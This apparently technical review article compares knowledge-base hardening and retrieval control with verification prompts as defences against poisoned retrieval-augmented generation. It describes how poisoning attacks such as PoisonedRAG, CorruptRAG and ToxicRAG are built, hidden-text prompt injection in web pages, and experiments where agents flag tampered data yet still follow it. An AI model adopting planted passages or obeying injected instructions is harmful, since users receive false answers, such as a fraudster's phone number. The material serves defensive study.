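# Hardening knowledge bases and controlling retrieval, compared with verification prompts

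## How retrieval-augmented systems work and how their sources are corrupted

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents for each question, and a language model uses them to answer it. Without retrieval, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall from training. That knowledge goes out of date and does not include a company's private files. Search assistants that read the live web use RAG, as do customer-service bots that consult a firm's help pages and agents that reread their notes from earlier sessions. The stored documents or records from which a system retrieves are its knowledge base, which can range from a few hundred help pages to a large part of the internet.

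A false document in the knowledge base can lead the model to give a false answer, so anyone who can write to the knowledge base can influence answers without changing the model. Operators can respond by adding a verification prompt, which is a general instruction for the model to check, doubt or cross-check what it reads. They can also act on the data, through knowledge-base hardening or retrieval control. Knowledge-base hardening controls what the system stores, who may write it, and how staff mark, correct or remove it. Retrieval control uses a rule or filter outside the prompt to decide which stored documents reach the model and with what weight. Which response works better depends a good deal on where in the system a bad document causes harm.

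### One question, start to finish

A hypothetical bank's assistant answers customers using the bank's help pages and a public customer forum. A customer asks what number to call about a lost card.

Long before that, the system has split every page and thread into short passages and run each passage through an embedding model. This is a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar vectors. When the question arrives, the retriever (the component that ranks stored documents by relevance) embeds the question as well and compares it with the stored passages. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, give the usual rule, which in simplified notation is:

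score(Q, T) = sim(embed(Q), embed(T))

Here Q is the question, T is a stored passage, and sim is commonly the dot product of their vectors or the cosine of the angle between them. The system adds the k highest-scoring passages, often a handful, to the prompt with the question, and the model uses both to write its answer.

The retrieval score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether the passage is true, so a forum post that opens with the customer's own wording may well outrank the help page that has the right number.

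*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 works and pairs each point where an attacker can act with a defence at the same point. Before retrieval, the bank can decide whether to admit forum posts to the knowledge base, record their provenance (where each came from and who changed it), and delete the bad ones. At retrieval, it can restrict, filter or re-rank the candidate passages. After retrieval, it can process the chosen passages separately so that no single one settles the answer, or it can change the prompt. The survey also covers access control, which protects private records from leaking and has less to do with wrong answers.

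Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues counted, 42 describe attacks that first target the knowledge base, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers focus mainly on protecting it. Most defences act later in the pipeline, and many of them assume that poisoned text looks odd, although newer attacks produce fluent text that fits in with neighbouring text. These counts don't show which defences work, but they suggest that there will be less evidence on the earliest controls than their importance warrants.

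### Four ways a stored document can be wrong

The lost-card question can go wrong in four ways, and only two of them involve an attacker.

A fraudster might plant a false fact by posting on the forum that the lost-card line has moved and giving his own number. He might instead plant an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection, by writing text that tells the model to disregard the other passages and give out his number. Both can produce the same wrong answer, but a detector that looks for commands will miss the false fact because that post contains no commands.

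The other two do not require malice. An employee may accidentally swap two digits when typing up the help page, or an old help page may still list a number that the bank retired last spring. The old number was once correct but has lost its retrieval-time validity, meaning that it is no longer in force when the system reads it. Agents with long-term memory are prone to the same problem.

A check that catches most typing errors this month will probably catch most of them next month, because typing errors don't adapt to it. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs documents to pass it, will rewrite the post until it gets through. Honest errors are harder to exclude by source, though, because they appear in trusted places. A rule that prefers the bank's help pages to the forum keeps out the fraudster's post but not the swapped digits on the help pages.

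### What a poisoned document has to do

A poisoned document is one that an attacker has planted or altered to produce a wrong answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, assume an attacker who can add text to the knowledge base by editing its sources, such as a Wikipedia page, but cannot alter users' questions. They tested seven attacks that aim to produce a specific false answer. In all seven, the attacker knows the question in advance but has no access to the stored documents or the model's internals. Some of these attacks require access to the retriever's parameters, while others treat it as a black box. Attackers may also try to make the system refuse to respond at all, or refuse whenever a chosen phrase appears.

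The standard measure of a targeted attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. For a poisoned document to succeed, the retriever must rank it in the top k, and the model must then give the answer the document supports. A document can meet only one of these conditions. Text stuffed with the question's words may rank first without changing the model's answer, while a convincing forgery on a slightly different subject may never be retrieved.

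In PoisonedRAG, the attack that most later ones are compared with, each planted passage has one part that makes it rank well and another that carries the false claim. In the black-box version, the ranking part is the question itself. The attacker normally plants several passages per question to fill more of the top k. This leaves a cluster of passages that all echo one question and all agree, which is fairly easy for a defender to notice.

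CorruptRAG needs only one planted passage, which says that the true answer used to be right but is now outdated. The honest passages in the context then no longer contradict the planted one, because they look like the old information it warned about. In the bank example, the fraudster would write that the number on the help pages stopped working in March.

In September 2026, ToxicRAG extended the same idea. Its single document contains an invented reason for the change and names several institutions that supposedly endorse the new answer. The attacker tests each draft on a stand-in model and may revise it if the model does not give the false answer. Lu and colleagues tested the attack on four models, using 100 questions from each of three standard question sets, and measured ASRs between 0.61 and 0.91. ToxicRAG equalled or beat the best competing one-document attack for every combination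 of model and question set, by up to 11 percentage points.

Those figures come from small indexes. For Natural Questions, a set drawn from real search queries, the full collection holds about 2.7 million documents, but the experiment indexed only 115 to 127 clean ones alongside the 100 planted documents, so nearly half of the index was poisoned. ASR was lowest, at 0.61 to 0.63, in the largest index, which had 9,139 clean passages, although the question sets also differ in other ways. The models were small as well, at 4 to 8 billion parameters, and Lu and colleagues left defences for later work. The experiment shows that models often accept a well-written account of a change in facts once they have read it. It does not measure how often such a document would be retrieved from a collection of millions.

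### Exposure and adoption

The two conditions translate into two probabilities. Exposure is the event that a corrupted document reaches the model's context. Adoption is the event that the model, once exposed, gives the answer or takes the action that the document supports. Then:

harm rate = P(exposure) × P(adoption given exposure)

Suppose 1,000 of the bank's customers ask about lost cards in a month, in many different wordings. The fraudster's post reaches the context 400 times, and the assistant gives out his number in 240 of those cases. Exposure is 0.4, adoption is 0.6, and the harm rate is 0.24.

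If the bank bars most forum posts from answers about card security, exposure falls to 0.1. With adoption still at 0.6, the harm rate drops to 0.06, or 60 customers. A verification prompt doesn't change exposure, because the model has already received the post when the instruction takes effect, but it may lower adoption. If it halved adoption to 0.3, the harm rate would be 0.12, or 120 customers. Using both measures would lower the harm rate to 0.03, or 30 customers.

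That last figure depends on the posts that get past the bar being no more persuasive than the ones it stopped, which is optimistic against an adaptive attacker. If the posts that get through are his most persuasive and the model adopts them 90% of the time, the bar alone leaves 90 customers with the wrong number instead of 60.

Exposure and adoption are also not fully independent. If a filter removes four out of five planted passages, exposure, strictly counted, has not changed, since one still got through. But the model now reads one false passage among several true ones, so adoption may well fall. Retrieval controls therefore mainly lower exposure, with some effect on adoption. A model also sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake, without having read any planted document, and a careful test subtracts those cases.

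The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues lets one see the factors moving separately. Beside each ASR they report a retrieval score, F1, which is high when planted texts make up most of what the retriever returns and few of them are left behind. It is only a rough proxy for exposure. On the original Natural Questions data, black-box PoisonedRAG and the CorruptRAG variant that a language model rewrites had almost the same retrieval score, 0.96 and 0.95, yet their ASRs were 0.62 and 0.88. Zhang and colleagues then added more passages containing the correct answers:

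| Natural Questions data | PoisonedRAG: F1 | PoisonedRAG: ASR | CorruptRAG: F1 | CorruptRAG: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Medium expansion | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Large expansion | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Extra true passages made both attacks less successful, partly by pushing planted text out of the top k. In the medium expansion, CorruptRAG's planted text ranked slightly lower than PoisonedRAG's, but the attack succeeded more than four times as often. This is probably because CorruptRAG's text explains away the true answer, so the model is more likely to adopt the planted answer even when it also retrieves the true one.

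ASR also covers only the questions an attacker chose. Most customers ask about something else, so the harm rate across all traffic can be far lower than any number in the table.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published *GEO for Geopolitics*, by Carl Miller, Hannah Perry and Flynn Devine. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of getting content into AI answers. The study concerned the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human-rights group. It was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, and is under US and EU sanctions. The researchers took 50 propaganda narratives from ten of the Foundation's articles, wrote prompts about them in English, French and German, and gave the prompts to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral (Nilsson-Julien, 2026,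 *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*).

Of 3,000 responses, 16.6% served the operation's aims, either by endorsing its claims or by treating them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the reader that the source was under sanctions, and about 52% rejected or debunked the claims. Miller (2026) adds in *AI Manipulation* that the answers cited the operation's content through 437 different links, across sites that made one source look like many. He also reports that 98% of the pages audited gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text, which he takes as a sign that the operation had configured its pages for machines.

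That last inference is weak. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post, points out that a standard WordPress plugin automatically adds the setting, which lets search engines show an excerpt of any length. Demos's own website supports this point, since its page for *Epistemic Security* (2026), a report on British information policy, has the same setting in its header.

The post also objects that the test could not distinguish retrieval from memory, since the models might have absorbed the stories in training. This objection has some force, but the models cited specific pages, which is decent evidence that they fetched them. A model can also recall an address from training, so only retrieval logs would settle the question. The wording of the prompts is a bigger limitation. The researchers built them from the Foundation's own stories, so the questions matched the planted pages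 about as closely as possible. This design raises exposure, so the 16.6% figure is some evidence about adoption but very little about how often ordinary users encounter this material. OpenAI replied that the model tested had since been retired and had been available only to developers.

Other evidence suggests that hostile-state sources often reach AI answers without special engineering. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence examined 31,739 AI answers about elections in Latvia and Sweden. According to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*, only 44 of the 4,531 citations to hostile-state sources led to the Pravda network, which mass-produces propaganda. The assistants cited the Russian foreign ministry and established outlets such as Sputnik far more often.

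Thin coverage seems to matter more. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream media had barely covered. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or aligned sites in about 70% of its 128 answers. This is the reverse of the benchmark's expansion experiment, because when only propagandists have written about a subject, all of the top k results come from them.

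Intent to corrupt sources is easier to document than success. In June 2026 Bloomberg reviewed 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, the documents describe a plan for reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks meant to shape what search engines and AI systems treat as reliable. Demos studied a different organisation, so these plans cannot fill the gap in its evidence.

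In an investigation for Chinese state television, also described by The Cipher Brief, researchers used a commercial tool to flood the web with fake reviews of a fitness tracker called the Apollo-9. Within hours, chatbots were recommending it. Because the product did not exist and the reviews were only hours old, the chatbots could not plausibly have learned about it in training. Tools of this kind sell openly for roughly $520 to $4,765 per three-month subscription.

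Deliberate poisoning of live retrieval therefore works, and at least one Russian firm has planned for it. The Demos study adds good evidence that a known propaganda source reaches commercial models and sometimes affects their answers, but it does not establish that the Foundation built its pages for that purpose. For an operator, the more pressing uncertainty is whether a model retrieves the material or remembers it from training, because the available remedies differ. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) notes that an operator can block a domain when the system fetches its sources, but cannot do so once the material is in the training data.

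## What a verification prompt can and cannot do

How far a verification prompt lowers adoption depends on what the model can check a retrieved passage against.

Operators usually put a verification prompt in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every question. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects typical wordings from research papers and public code repositories. One tells the model to "check the provided context carefully for correcting potentially false information", and another tells it to answer "using real-world knowledge". Others require the model to cite the sentence behind each claim, to ask for clarification when passages conflict, or to ignore any instructions inside a document.

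Adding a sentence like this takes a minute, but it gives the model no information about which passage is wrong. The model has to work that out by comparing a passage with its parametric knowledge, with the other passages, or with new search results if it can search again.

None of these comparisons helps much with the bank's lost-card question. The model's training data probably either lacked the bank's number or contained one the bank has since retired. If the help page and the fraudster's post both reach the context, the model has two numbers and no indication of which source the bank trusts. If the fraudster has planted four posts, most of the passages give his number. Searching again with the same question returns the same posts, because the knowledge base hasn't changed.

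A verification prompt changes how readily the model discards a passage. Discarding passages more readily is almost entirely beneficial if the model can tell true ones from false ones. Otherwise, the model discards good passages along with bad ones, and a test that reports only attack success rate (ASR) won't show the loss of good passages.

### The best evidence for prompts

Dai and colleagues ran five poisoning attacks on a RAG system that answered questions from Natural Questions. They used five models released between July 2024 and March 2025 and tried every combination of three added instructions: keep the answer short, check the context, and use real-world knowledge.

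The last two instructions together cut the ASR of black-box PoisonedRAG from 91% to 44% on GPT-4o mini (July 2024) and from 81% to 24% on DeepSeek R1 (January 2025). The retriever returned 96% of the planted passages throughout, so the improvement came from the models adopting them less often.

However, the 91% and 81% come from a prompt that demanded short answers, and Dai and colleagues themselves report that this demand suppresses self-correction, their term for a model overriding false context. The comparison therefore changes two things at once. The paper's appendix gives results for all eight combinations, which makes it possible to separate them. Averaged over the 25 pairings of attack and model, the ASRs are:

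| Checking instruction | No demand for brevity | Short answer demanded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 73.6% |
| Check the context | 32.5% | 47.0% |
| Use real-world knowledge | 35.1% | 51.0% |
| Both | 22.9% | 31.1% |

ASR is about 51 points lower in the best cell than in the worst. Dropping the demand for brevity accounts for 18 of those points if it comes first and 8 if it comes last, so the checking instructions account for most of the reduction in either order. In the fairest single comparison, which keeps the length rule fixed, the two checking instructions cut average ASR from 56.0% to 22.9%. On the same basis, ASR for black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 78% to 44% on GPT-4o mini and from 53% to 24% on DeepSeek R1. These drops are smaller than those in the headline pairs, but still substantial for two sentences of text.

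It is less clear why brevity matters so much. The demand for brevity raised ASR from 53% to 81% even for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes out its thinking before the final answer, so a lack of room to work through a conflict may not be the whole explanation. Scoring may explain part of the increase. In the paper's main evaluation, an attack succeeds only if the response contains the attacker's answer and omits the correct one. A long reply that gives both numbers for the lost-card line would count as a successful defence, although the customer might still call the fraudster.

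The paper's headline average, a fall from 82.3% to 22.3%, also looks slightly too good, probably because it mixes two sets of attacks. The 82.3% matches the starting average for the three strongest attacks (both versions of PoisonedRAG, plus GASLITE, which appends machine-optimised text to make a passage rank first). With both checking instructions in place, those three average 26.1%. The 22.3% is closer to the average for all five attacks, which started at 73.6%. A consistent comparison changes the result by only a few points.

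The improvement must have come from the model's parametric knowledge. In the main evaluation, the system retrieved five passages per question, and under PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, nearly all five came from the attacker. The model therefore had almost no unpoisoned passages to compare them with. Natural Questions is well suited to parametric knowledge because its questions have public answers that often appear in a large model's training data.

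Results on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page, fit this explanation. With the strongest verification prompt, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 19% of Natural Questions items and 37% of HotpotQA items against DeepSeek R1, and on 39% and 50% against GPT-4o mini. A model is less likely to remember a whole chain of facts than a single one, although the two question sets also differ in other ways. GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025), the newest model in the study, had the lowest attack success rates on both sets, at 16% and 23%.

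The wording should also fit the attack. On GPT-OSS-120B, a PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 16% of questions when the prompt required citations, discouraged guessing and told the model to ignore embedded instructions. When the prompt only told the model to ignore embedded instructions, the attack succeeded on 39%. The difference makes sense because PoisonedRAG plants false facts, which contain no instructions to ignore.

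CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG explain away the true answer, which none of the five attacks was designed to do. A passage claiming that the answer changed in March makes what the model learned in training look outdated, so an instruction to use real-world knowledge would probably help less. The instruction also doesn't help the model distinguish a forged update from a real one. If the bank did change its number in March, a model that relies on its training instead of the help page will give out the old number.

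Dai and colleagues' attack tampers with the retriever so that it also delivers text discouraging the model from checking. This brought the attack success rate back to between 65% and 95% under their strongest verification prompts.

### Rejecting a passage leaves the model with its fallback

A model that rejects a passage still has to answer. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind the poisoning benchmark, measured how good that fallback answer is in *Don't Blindly Trust It*. They gave agents HotpotQA questions and up to eight steps to search a Wikipedia-like collection, read pages and answer. They kept the prompt and tools the same and changed only the search results. In one condition the results were faithful, in another they contained no evidence, and in a third they were paragraphs from pages the agent had not asked for.

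The scores below are F1, which here measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Clean results | No evidence | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024) | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |

Every model scored lower with misleading search results than with none. GPT-4o scored 52.7 from memory but only 2.8 when the searches kept returning the wrong paragraphs. It used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps, which suggests that it kept searching when it should have answered from memory. These scores therefore can't be used as adoption rates, because a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model accepted false claims.

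Wrong but on-topic pages did nearly as much damage, leaving Qwen2.5-7B at 9.5. When only the first search was misleading, clean results from later searches limited the harm, and the model recovered to 39.1.

The gaps between the columns show what a check is worth. Rejecting bad evidence gains the difference between the "no evidence" and "misleading" scores, while wrongly rejecting good evidence loses the difference between "clean" and "no evidence". For a system that sees a mixture of the two, a rough estimate is:

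net gain = c × (1 − m) × (F − B) − (1 − c) × f × (A − F)

Here c is the share of evidence that is corrupt, m is the check's miss rate (the share of corrupt evidence it lets through), and f is its false-positive rate (the share of clean evidence it wrongly blocks). A is the score with clean evidence, F is the score with no evidence, and B is the score with misleading evidence.

Suppose that 5% of the evidence is corrupt, and that a check rejects 80% of the corrupt evidence and 10% of the clean evidence. With the scores above, GPT-4o gains about 0.8 points, while Qwen2.5-7B loses 1.4 and Llama-3.1-8B loses 3.3. The results differ because the models differ in how well they answer without evidence. The low corruption rate matters too, because when most of the evidence is clean, the check rejects more clean evidence than corrupt evidence.

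Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested a check whose actual results can be compared with this formula. Their re-query check runs each search twice, accepts the result if the two returned texts share at least half their combined vocabulary, and otherwise reports that the search found nothing. In the simulation, each search had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of returning corrupt text. On Qwen2.5-7B, the check never accepted a corrupt result.

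It discarded a lot of good ones, though. A clean result survives only if the repeat search is also clean, so at 30% corruption about half of all results should pass (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The check in fact accepted 527 of 1,043. At 70% corruption it accepted 106 of 1,279, or 8%, although about 30% of single searches would have been clean. Its false-positive rate is therefore roughly equal to the corruption rate. Putting that into the formula, with a miss rate of zero, gives these changes in F1:

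| Model | | 30% corrupt | 50% corrupt | 70% corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Formula | +0.6 | +3.2 | +7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Measured | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Formula | −6.8 | −7.7 | −5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Measured | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

The formula assumes each question uses a single search, so its near match for Qwen2.5-7B is partly luck, and it overstates the loss for Llama-3.1-8B. But it correctly predicts the direction of the change for both models, and it shows how a check that never accepts corrupt text can still make a system worse. Llama-3.1-8B scores only 2.9 without evidence, so losing almost any evidence to the check leaves it unable to answer.

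The same pattern may hold within a single model. Zhang, Wan and colleagues split the questions by whether Qwen2.5-7B could answer them without search. At 70% corruption, the re-query check improved results by 27 points on the 73 questions the model could answer and lowered them by about 1 point on the other 227. Another split, based on the agent's own no-evidence runs, produced a gain of 50 points, but it is close to circular because a check that rejects nearly everything mostly reproduces the no-evidence run. The results did not consistently meet the preset significance threshold, and the researchers treat them only as directional evidence.

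They also tried a plain sceptical prompt warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable. It raised F1 by 2.9 to 5.7 points on Qwen2.5-7B and by 1.4 to 4.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B. These gains look small beside the *DisarmRAG* results. The two studies use different measures, but fallback knowledge probably explains much of the gap, because Dai and colleagues tested larger models on questions those models could often answer from memory. Trying the sceptical prompt on GPT-4o would have been the best test of this explanation, but the results cover only the two small models.

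An operator's choice therefore depends on the subject matter. A prompt that tells the model to fall back on what it learned in training is reasonable for a general assistant answering questions about history or geography. But a company usually installs RAG to supply prices, policies or phone numbers that the model didn't learn in training, so a fallback answer would be a guess. In that case the model should decline to answer or refer the customer to a person, and the operator has to specify that behaviour separately.

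A model can also sound doubtful without changing what it does. In the Qwen2.5-7B runs, the agent failed more often when its first step was longer or contained more hedging. It wrote as if it were uncertain, then followed the misleading evidence. A bank assistant might reply, "I couldn't fully confirm this, but the lost-card line appears to have moved", and then give the fraudster's number. An operator who judged the prompt by how cautious the replies sounded would think it was working, so a test should check whether the reply gives the correct number.

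### When the check reads the same corrupted data

An agent that can search again seems to avoid the problem of weak fallback knowledge because it can look for new evidence. Tao and Yin (2026) tested this in *When Tools Silently Lie* with ToxicBench, a set of data-analysis tasks on small tables. A program between the agent and its tools alters a result before the agent receives it, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. The table itself stays correct, so the agent can find the right answer by looking again.

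The newest models tested, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-35B, all came out in the first half of 2026. With one common agent framework and no added verification step, each solved all 34 numerical tasks when the tools returned correct results. When the results were altered, they solved 32%, 68% and 38% respectively. A model that does very well on correct data can evidently still be easy to mislead, though these figures may not apply to models released since.

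Tao and Yin then compared four ways of running Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) on 118 tasks:

| Method | Success on corrupted tasks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary attempt | 0.89 | 16.9 seconds |
| Second run told to verify the first answer | 0.90 | 33.6 seconds |
| Same, with a generic checklist | 0.97 | 39.8 seconds |
| Plain second attempt, ignoring the first | 1.00 | 35.9 seconds |

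The checklist includes units, filters, denominators and whether each value belongs to the right label. It added about 23 seconds to a single attempt, more than doubling the time, and did no better than starting again.

The plain second attempt succeeded because the experiment altered only one result per task, so the tools returned unaltered results on the second run. The same was true of the verifying run, but it also received the first answer, labelled as an untrusted claim, which may have biased it toward that answer.

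The 0.90 for verification is probably too low, however. Tao and Yin had people rescore 20 tasks, and on those the success rate for verification rose from 0.80 under automatic scoring to 1.00, equal to the plain second attempt, because the automatic scorer had missed some correct answers in the verifying run's replies. The ranking of the three two-run methods is therefore uncertain. The experiment supports the claim that a second run helps when the data has become clean in the meantime, but it gives no evidence that an instruction to verify helps further.

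A controlled experiment on 24 tasks from public data sets clarifies the role of evidence. Each task began with corrupted evidence. The researchers then controlled what the second stage would see and ran it twice. Given fresh clean evidence, the agent corrected itself in 47 of 48 reviews and 48 of 48 plain retries. When every relevant field was corrupt, both methods scored 0 out of 48. These tasks required a numerical answer in a set format, so real work will be messier.

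A poisoned document in a knowledge base behaves more like the second condition, because it remains there and the same question will usually retrieve it again. The success of the plain second attempt is therefore encouraging for systems whose tools fail occasionally, but it has little bearing on a forum post that stays up for months. Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which later results could be corrupt as well. Their scorer found 101 cases in which the agent made a relevant check and still gave the attacker's answer. In 78 of those cases, every relevant check had returned corrupt data.

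Re-checking can work well when the check doesn't depend on the information that is wrong. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) concerns agents that decide early which record a request refers to and carry that choice through later steps. When the experimenters injected a wrong choice at the start, a rule that locked it in made the error spread three times as much on average across eight models, and 8.5 times as much on Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). One extra call to a small, cheap model reduced the spread by 79%, compared with 80% for an ideal checker. The bank could use a check like this to confirm that the agent has the right customer before blocking a card. The check would help much less if the customer record itself were wrong.

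In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) replayed 23-step financial-advice conversations about investments while manipulating the market data that the agent received. They reversed the 1-to-5 risk scores, so that Tesla's 5 appeared as a 1, and added headlines that matched the false scores. They tested seven models: Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024); Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-32B (both spring 2025); GPT-5.2, Ministral 3 14B and Mistral Large 3 (all December 2025); and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026).

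In 1,563 turns with manipulated data, no agent explicitly questioned whether the data was reliable. The agents recommended products too risky for the customer in 65% to 93% of these turns. That range overstates the effect of the manipulation, because the agents had only ten stocks to choose from and made unsuitable recommendations in 46% to 78% of turns even with unmanipulated data. The agents were also designed to base their advice on the tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the reversal in about 5 of its 230 turns but still based its advice on the numbers.

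Those runs had no verification step. The later conference version of the paper, *Sell Me This Stock*, covers eight models and tests two kinds of check. Prompting the agent to verify its own work failed because the agent relied on the same manipulated data for the check. A cross-check against the model's parametric knowledge detected the manipulation much better, flagging it in 99% to 100% of turns on a frontier model. But the recommendations were no more suitable overall, because the agent still recommended unsuitable products after identifying the tampering.

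Here the model detected the problem, but its warning did not change what it did. Llama-3.1-8B failed for a different reason, because it lacked the knowledge to answer once the check had removed the evidence. In the *DisarmRAG* experiments, rejecting the false passage was almost the same as giving the right answer. An agent that ranks products has to detect the problem and then act on it in a separate decision, and a prompt doesn't guarantee that it will.

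An operator can enforce that step outside the model by withholding a flagged record or blocking the recommendation. Wu and colleagues tried a simple monitor that compared each displayed risk score with a trusted reference copy. It caught every instance of the full reversal. It missed changes of a single point on the risk scale because they were within its tolerance, but those changes still produced 61% as much drift in the recommendations as the full attack. It also could not detect slanted headlines, because they did not change the numbers.

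## Deciding what may enter the knowledge base

The monitor that compared risk scores with a reference copy worked because the attacker could not change that copy. Admission control is meant to give the whole knowledge base some of the same protection by setting rules for who may add a document and what checks it must pass. If a bad document never enters, the retriever cannot return it, whatever the question and whichever model writes the answer.

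The survey by Xu and colleagues found far more papers on attacks at this stage than on defences. Two of the four defences, D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers, deal with recording where documents come from. The other two trace a bad answer back to the passages behind it, so they help only after the system has given one. The survey's count ends in April 2026, and several of the experiments below are newer. Most of these experiments test a single system, so their exact numbers may not apply to others.

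### From the list of routes to the version log

An operator begins by listing every route by which text enters the knowledge base. The list needs to be thorough because, as *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) notes, a read-only database connection stops an agent from writing false records but not someone who comes in through the ingestion pipeline, direct administration or a compromised supplier. The bank's list would start with the help-page editor and the forum. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, a news report on research by the security company Forcepoint, adds routes that are easier to overlook, such as support tickets, email footers, chat messages and PDFs with hidden text.

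The operator then limits who can write on each route. Changing an existing page should have a stricter rule than adding a new one, because a change can replace a true statement that people already rely on. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) describes a scheme in which one key is enough to add text, but changing existing text requires signatures from several editors. Programs that write need limits too. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tests Aegis, an agent memory system in which a writer can give its text a lower trust level than its own but never a higher one.

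Next, the system binds each document to an authenticated source, recording who submitted it, by which route and when. It must do this on arrival because nobody can reliably work out the origin from the text later. *SMSR* (2026) offers a proof that a filter judging stored entries only by their content cannot give a worst-case guarantee. The proof assumes that fluent text can always be found close to the target question in the retriever's vector space, and it constructs an entry that passes any threshold the filter sets. It covers only deterministic filters facing an attacker with unlimited resources, so content filters may still be useful in practice.

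Hidden text should be removed before anything else reads the document. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Forcepoint's account of its own research, describes a travel page with a visible weather notice and three hidden sentences that tell an agent to remember a fake company as the official emergency booking provider. The tool that converts the page to plain text keeps the hidden sentences along with the notice, so the agent stores the fake provider and may recommend it a month later.

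Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, proposes removing invisible characters and hidden layers and then measuring how much of the document has gone:

hidden share = 1 − (length after cleaning ÷ original length)

Patil's system blocks a document if the share is above 0.20 and flags it above 0.05. In the text that Faizan's agent receives, the hidden sentences make up about 80%. In a page with 10,000 characters of ordinary text, the same sentences would make up only 2% and raise no flag, so the protection comes from removing them, and the share serves as an alarm. The system also has to remove text hidden by any method. Patil's implementation notes mention only invisible characters, and removing those would not have helped with the travel page.

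The next step screens the cleaned text for embedded instructions and duplicates. Removing duplicates stops an attacker from crowding the top k with copies of one claim. *TriFleetRCA* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) describes similar crowding, without an attacker, in a system that diagnoses software faults. Collapsing repeated log lines before ranking them raised the share of correct diagnoses from 75% to 90% at about the same prompt length, though with only 20 runs per condition, the difference could be due to chance.

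Changes to payment details, approval limits or security contacts should wait in quarantine until a second person has checked them against a source other than the document. For a new phone number for reporting lost cards, that person could call the team that runs the line. The system logs every version with its author and date, so that staff can see what changed and restore the earlier text.

### How a signature exposes an altered document

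A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code, and changing a single character produces a completely different code. Anyone can compute a hash, though, so an attacker who can rewrite both the document and the hash stored beside it can replace the hash with one that matches. A keyed code, usually an HMAC, also depends on a secret key, and without that key the attacker can't produce a matching code. A digital signature uses a private key to sign and a public key to check, so a program that can check documents can't forge them.

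Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, store a keyed code with each public entry, computed over both its text and its vector. The system later recomputes the code and compares:

accept only if HMAC(key, current text, current vector) = stored code

If the codes differ, the system treats the entry as tampered with and triggers a rollback. Zhou and colleagues run this check when a user's session starts, so a change made during the session could go unnoticed. An operator can catch such changes by checking the handful of retrieved passages just before they enter the prompt. Patil estimates that hashing and verifying a document takes about a millisecond.

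Suppose the bank's payment policy, now in its seventh version, requires two managers to approve any payment above £10,000. When the policy enters the knowledge base, the system uses a secret key to compute a code from the document's name, version number and text. The code begins 8c41. An attacker who has broken into the database but doesn't have the key changes £10,000 to £100,000. A clerk then asks the assistant whether a £60,000 payment needs a second approval, and the retriever returns the altered passage. The system recomputes the code and gets one that begins 1fb7. Because the codes differ, it withholds the passage, restores version seven from the log and alerts staff. Without the check, the assistant would probably have told the clerk that one approval was enough.

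How much the check catches depends on what the attacker can do and on what the system stores:

| Attacker's action | Plain hash beside the document | Keyed code | Keyed code and separate record of the latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the text | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Edits the text and replaces the stored code | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Restores version six with its old, valid code | Missed | Missed | Caught |
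| Gets an authorised editor to sign false text | Missed | Missed | Missed |

*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) tested the last two cases on a small computer that receives its documents in signed packs. A basic verifier accepted an older pack, but a stricter one rejected it because its sequence number was not newer. The stricter verifier also rejected expired packs and packs signed with a revoked key.

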